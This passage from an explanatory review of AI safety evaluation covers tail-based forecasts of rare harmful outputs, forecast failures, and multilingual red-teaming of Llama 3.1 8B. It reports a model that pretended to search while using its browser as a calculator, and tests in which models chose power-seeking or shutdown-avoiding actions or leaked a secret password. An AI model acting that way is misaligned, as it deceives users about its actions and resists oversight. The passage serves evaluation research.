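$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and look at the ten highest scores. On this scale, the tail of the distribution is often close to a straight line. If one input in $n$ has a score above $\psi$, then

$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger values of $n$. In the following invented example, a tester has 1,000 inputs and wants to know what will happen with 100,000.

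| How rare the input is | Chance that it causes the behaviour | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

The measured probabilities are $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$. On the straight line, the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in the number of inputs, so the next values are $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-1}$. A model that seems very safe on 1,000 inputs could have a serious problem on 100,000.

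A probability of one in 100 million is too small to measure by repeating the test. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing one specific harmful response and calculating its probability from the model's word-by-word probabilities. This calculation is quick but leaves out every other wording of the same response.

The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, made using 900 requests, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

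In another experiment, closer to the problem of context, researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it to choose between two actions, one of them bad, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 for questions on which no tested instructions had made the bad action more likely than the good one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. A multiple-choice answer may also differ from what an agent would do with real tools.

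Even an accurate forecast doesn't identify the dangerous input. The disk-space agent's owner would know to expect a bad context, but not that it would involve disks or deadlines.

### When the tail has something else in it

Jones and colleagues assume that the test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs in actual use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even when this holds, if the tests happen to miss a rare kind of input. In one experiment, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, but a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the worst case lies far above it.

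They had designed that experiment to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real prompts. They used people's chatbot conversations that had been marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

This limits what we can learn from the method about error-forcing contexts, because a line fitted to the scores for normal backups would not show that a failing disk changes the agent's behaviour.

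Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and 60. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by behaving worse. Without one, the forecast error in one experiment fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability that the model would reveal a secret password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The training also requires a large set of inputs that includes the rare kind, so someone must already know that kind exists.

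Angell and colleagues improved a different part of the method by replacing the single harmful response with their estimate of the probability of *any* harmful response. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, they reliably forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. The test was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. The set also consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 original requests, split at random, so most requests in the second group closely resembled some in the first.

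### Failures that nobody listed

Drawing tests from actual use can reveal failures that nobody thought to list in advance. Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations with new models and had an automated system look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Looking back, they found that this system would have caught "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show this behaviour. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. However, this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

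Such a sample represents only the people who already use the product and whose conversations the developer can study. For example, OpenAI's sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls a related problem the *threat-model coverage gap*. A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and circumstances that a test considers. The gap is the difference between the population the test's designers had in mind and the population the system reaches. An automated search can cover the threat model thoroughly without expanding it.

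Gaikwad's first precedent is cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson examined fraud at bank cash machines and found that thieves had exploited faulty implementations, setup mistakes and weak human procedures, and had almost never broken the mathematics. Other researchers later showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by measuring how long a calculation took or how much current it drew. More thorough mathematical tests would not have revealed these weaknesses.

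In the medical cases, the tests left out groups of people. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device showed as normal.

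These cases don't all have the same cause. The cryptographers were looking in the wrong place, and a more imaginative search might have helped them. The American regulator excluded women deliberately, to protect them. Researchers had documented the problem with oximeters by 2005, fifteen years before the study that drew attention to it. In the medical cases, somebody with authority also had to decide that the missing people mattered.

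Gaikwad looked for the gap in AI by giving Llama 3.1 8B the same 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the English requests produced an unsafe response, but 35 of the 375 requests (9.3%) in the other languages did. The experiment ran on a laptop in about two hours.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain. Software translated the requests, and a small language model judged the responses without any native speaker checking them. Some apparent failures could therefore be translation or judging errors. Gaikwad presents the result as evidence that a gap exists and does not try to estimate its size.

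Developers could also close the gap by fixing problems after release. Gaikwad thinks this helps but depends on whose problems get reported. Incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include harm to people outside English-speaking countries.

Gaikwad's strongest claim is that automation can't find what its specification leaves out. This is convincing for a search that can only vary attacks within fixed categories. It is less clearly true when a tester asks a current language model to criticise the categories themselves, since the model's training data includes a great deal about other languages and countries. Gaikwad accepts that the argument would fail if an automated attacker confined to an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators do.

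Gaikwad proposes that evaluators report separately how efficiently they search a stated threat model and how quickly they discover uncatalogued categories of harm. Every benchmark should also state which languages, legal systems and uses it leaves out. The discovery rate needs the same caution as an overlap between two teams, because it falls both when few categories are left to find and when the same people keep looking in the same places.
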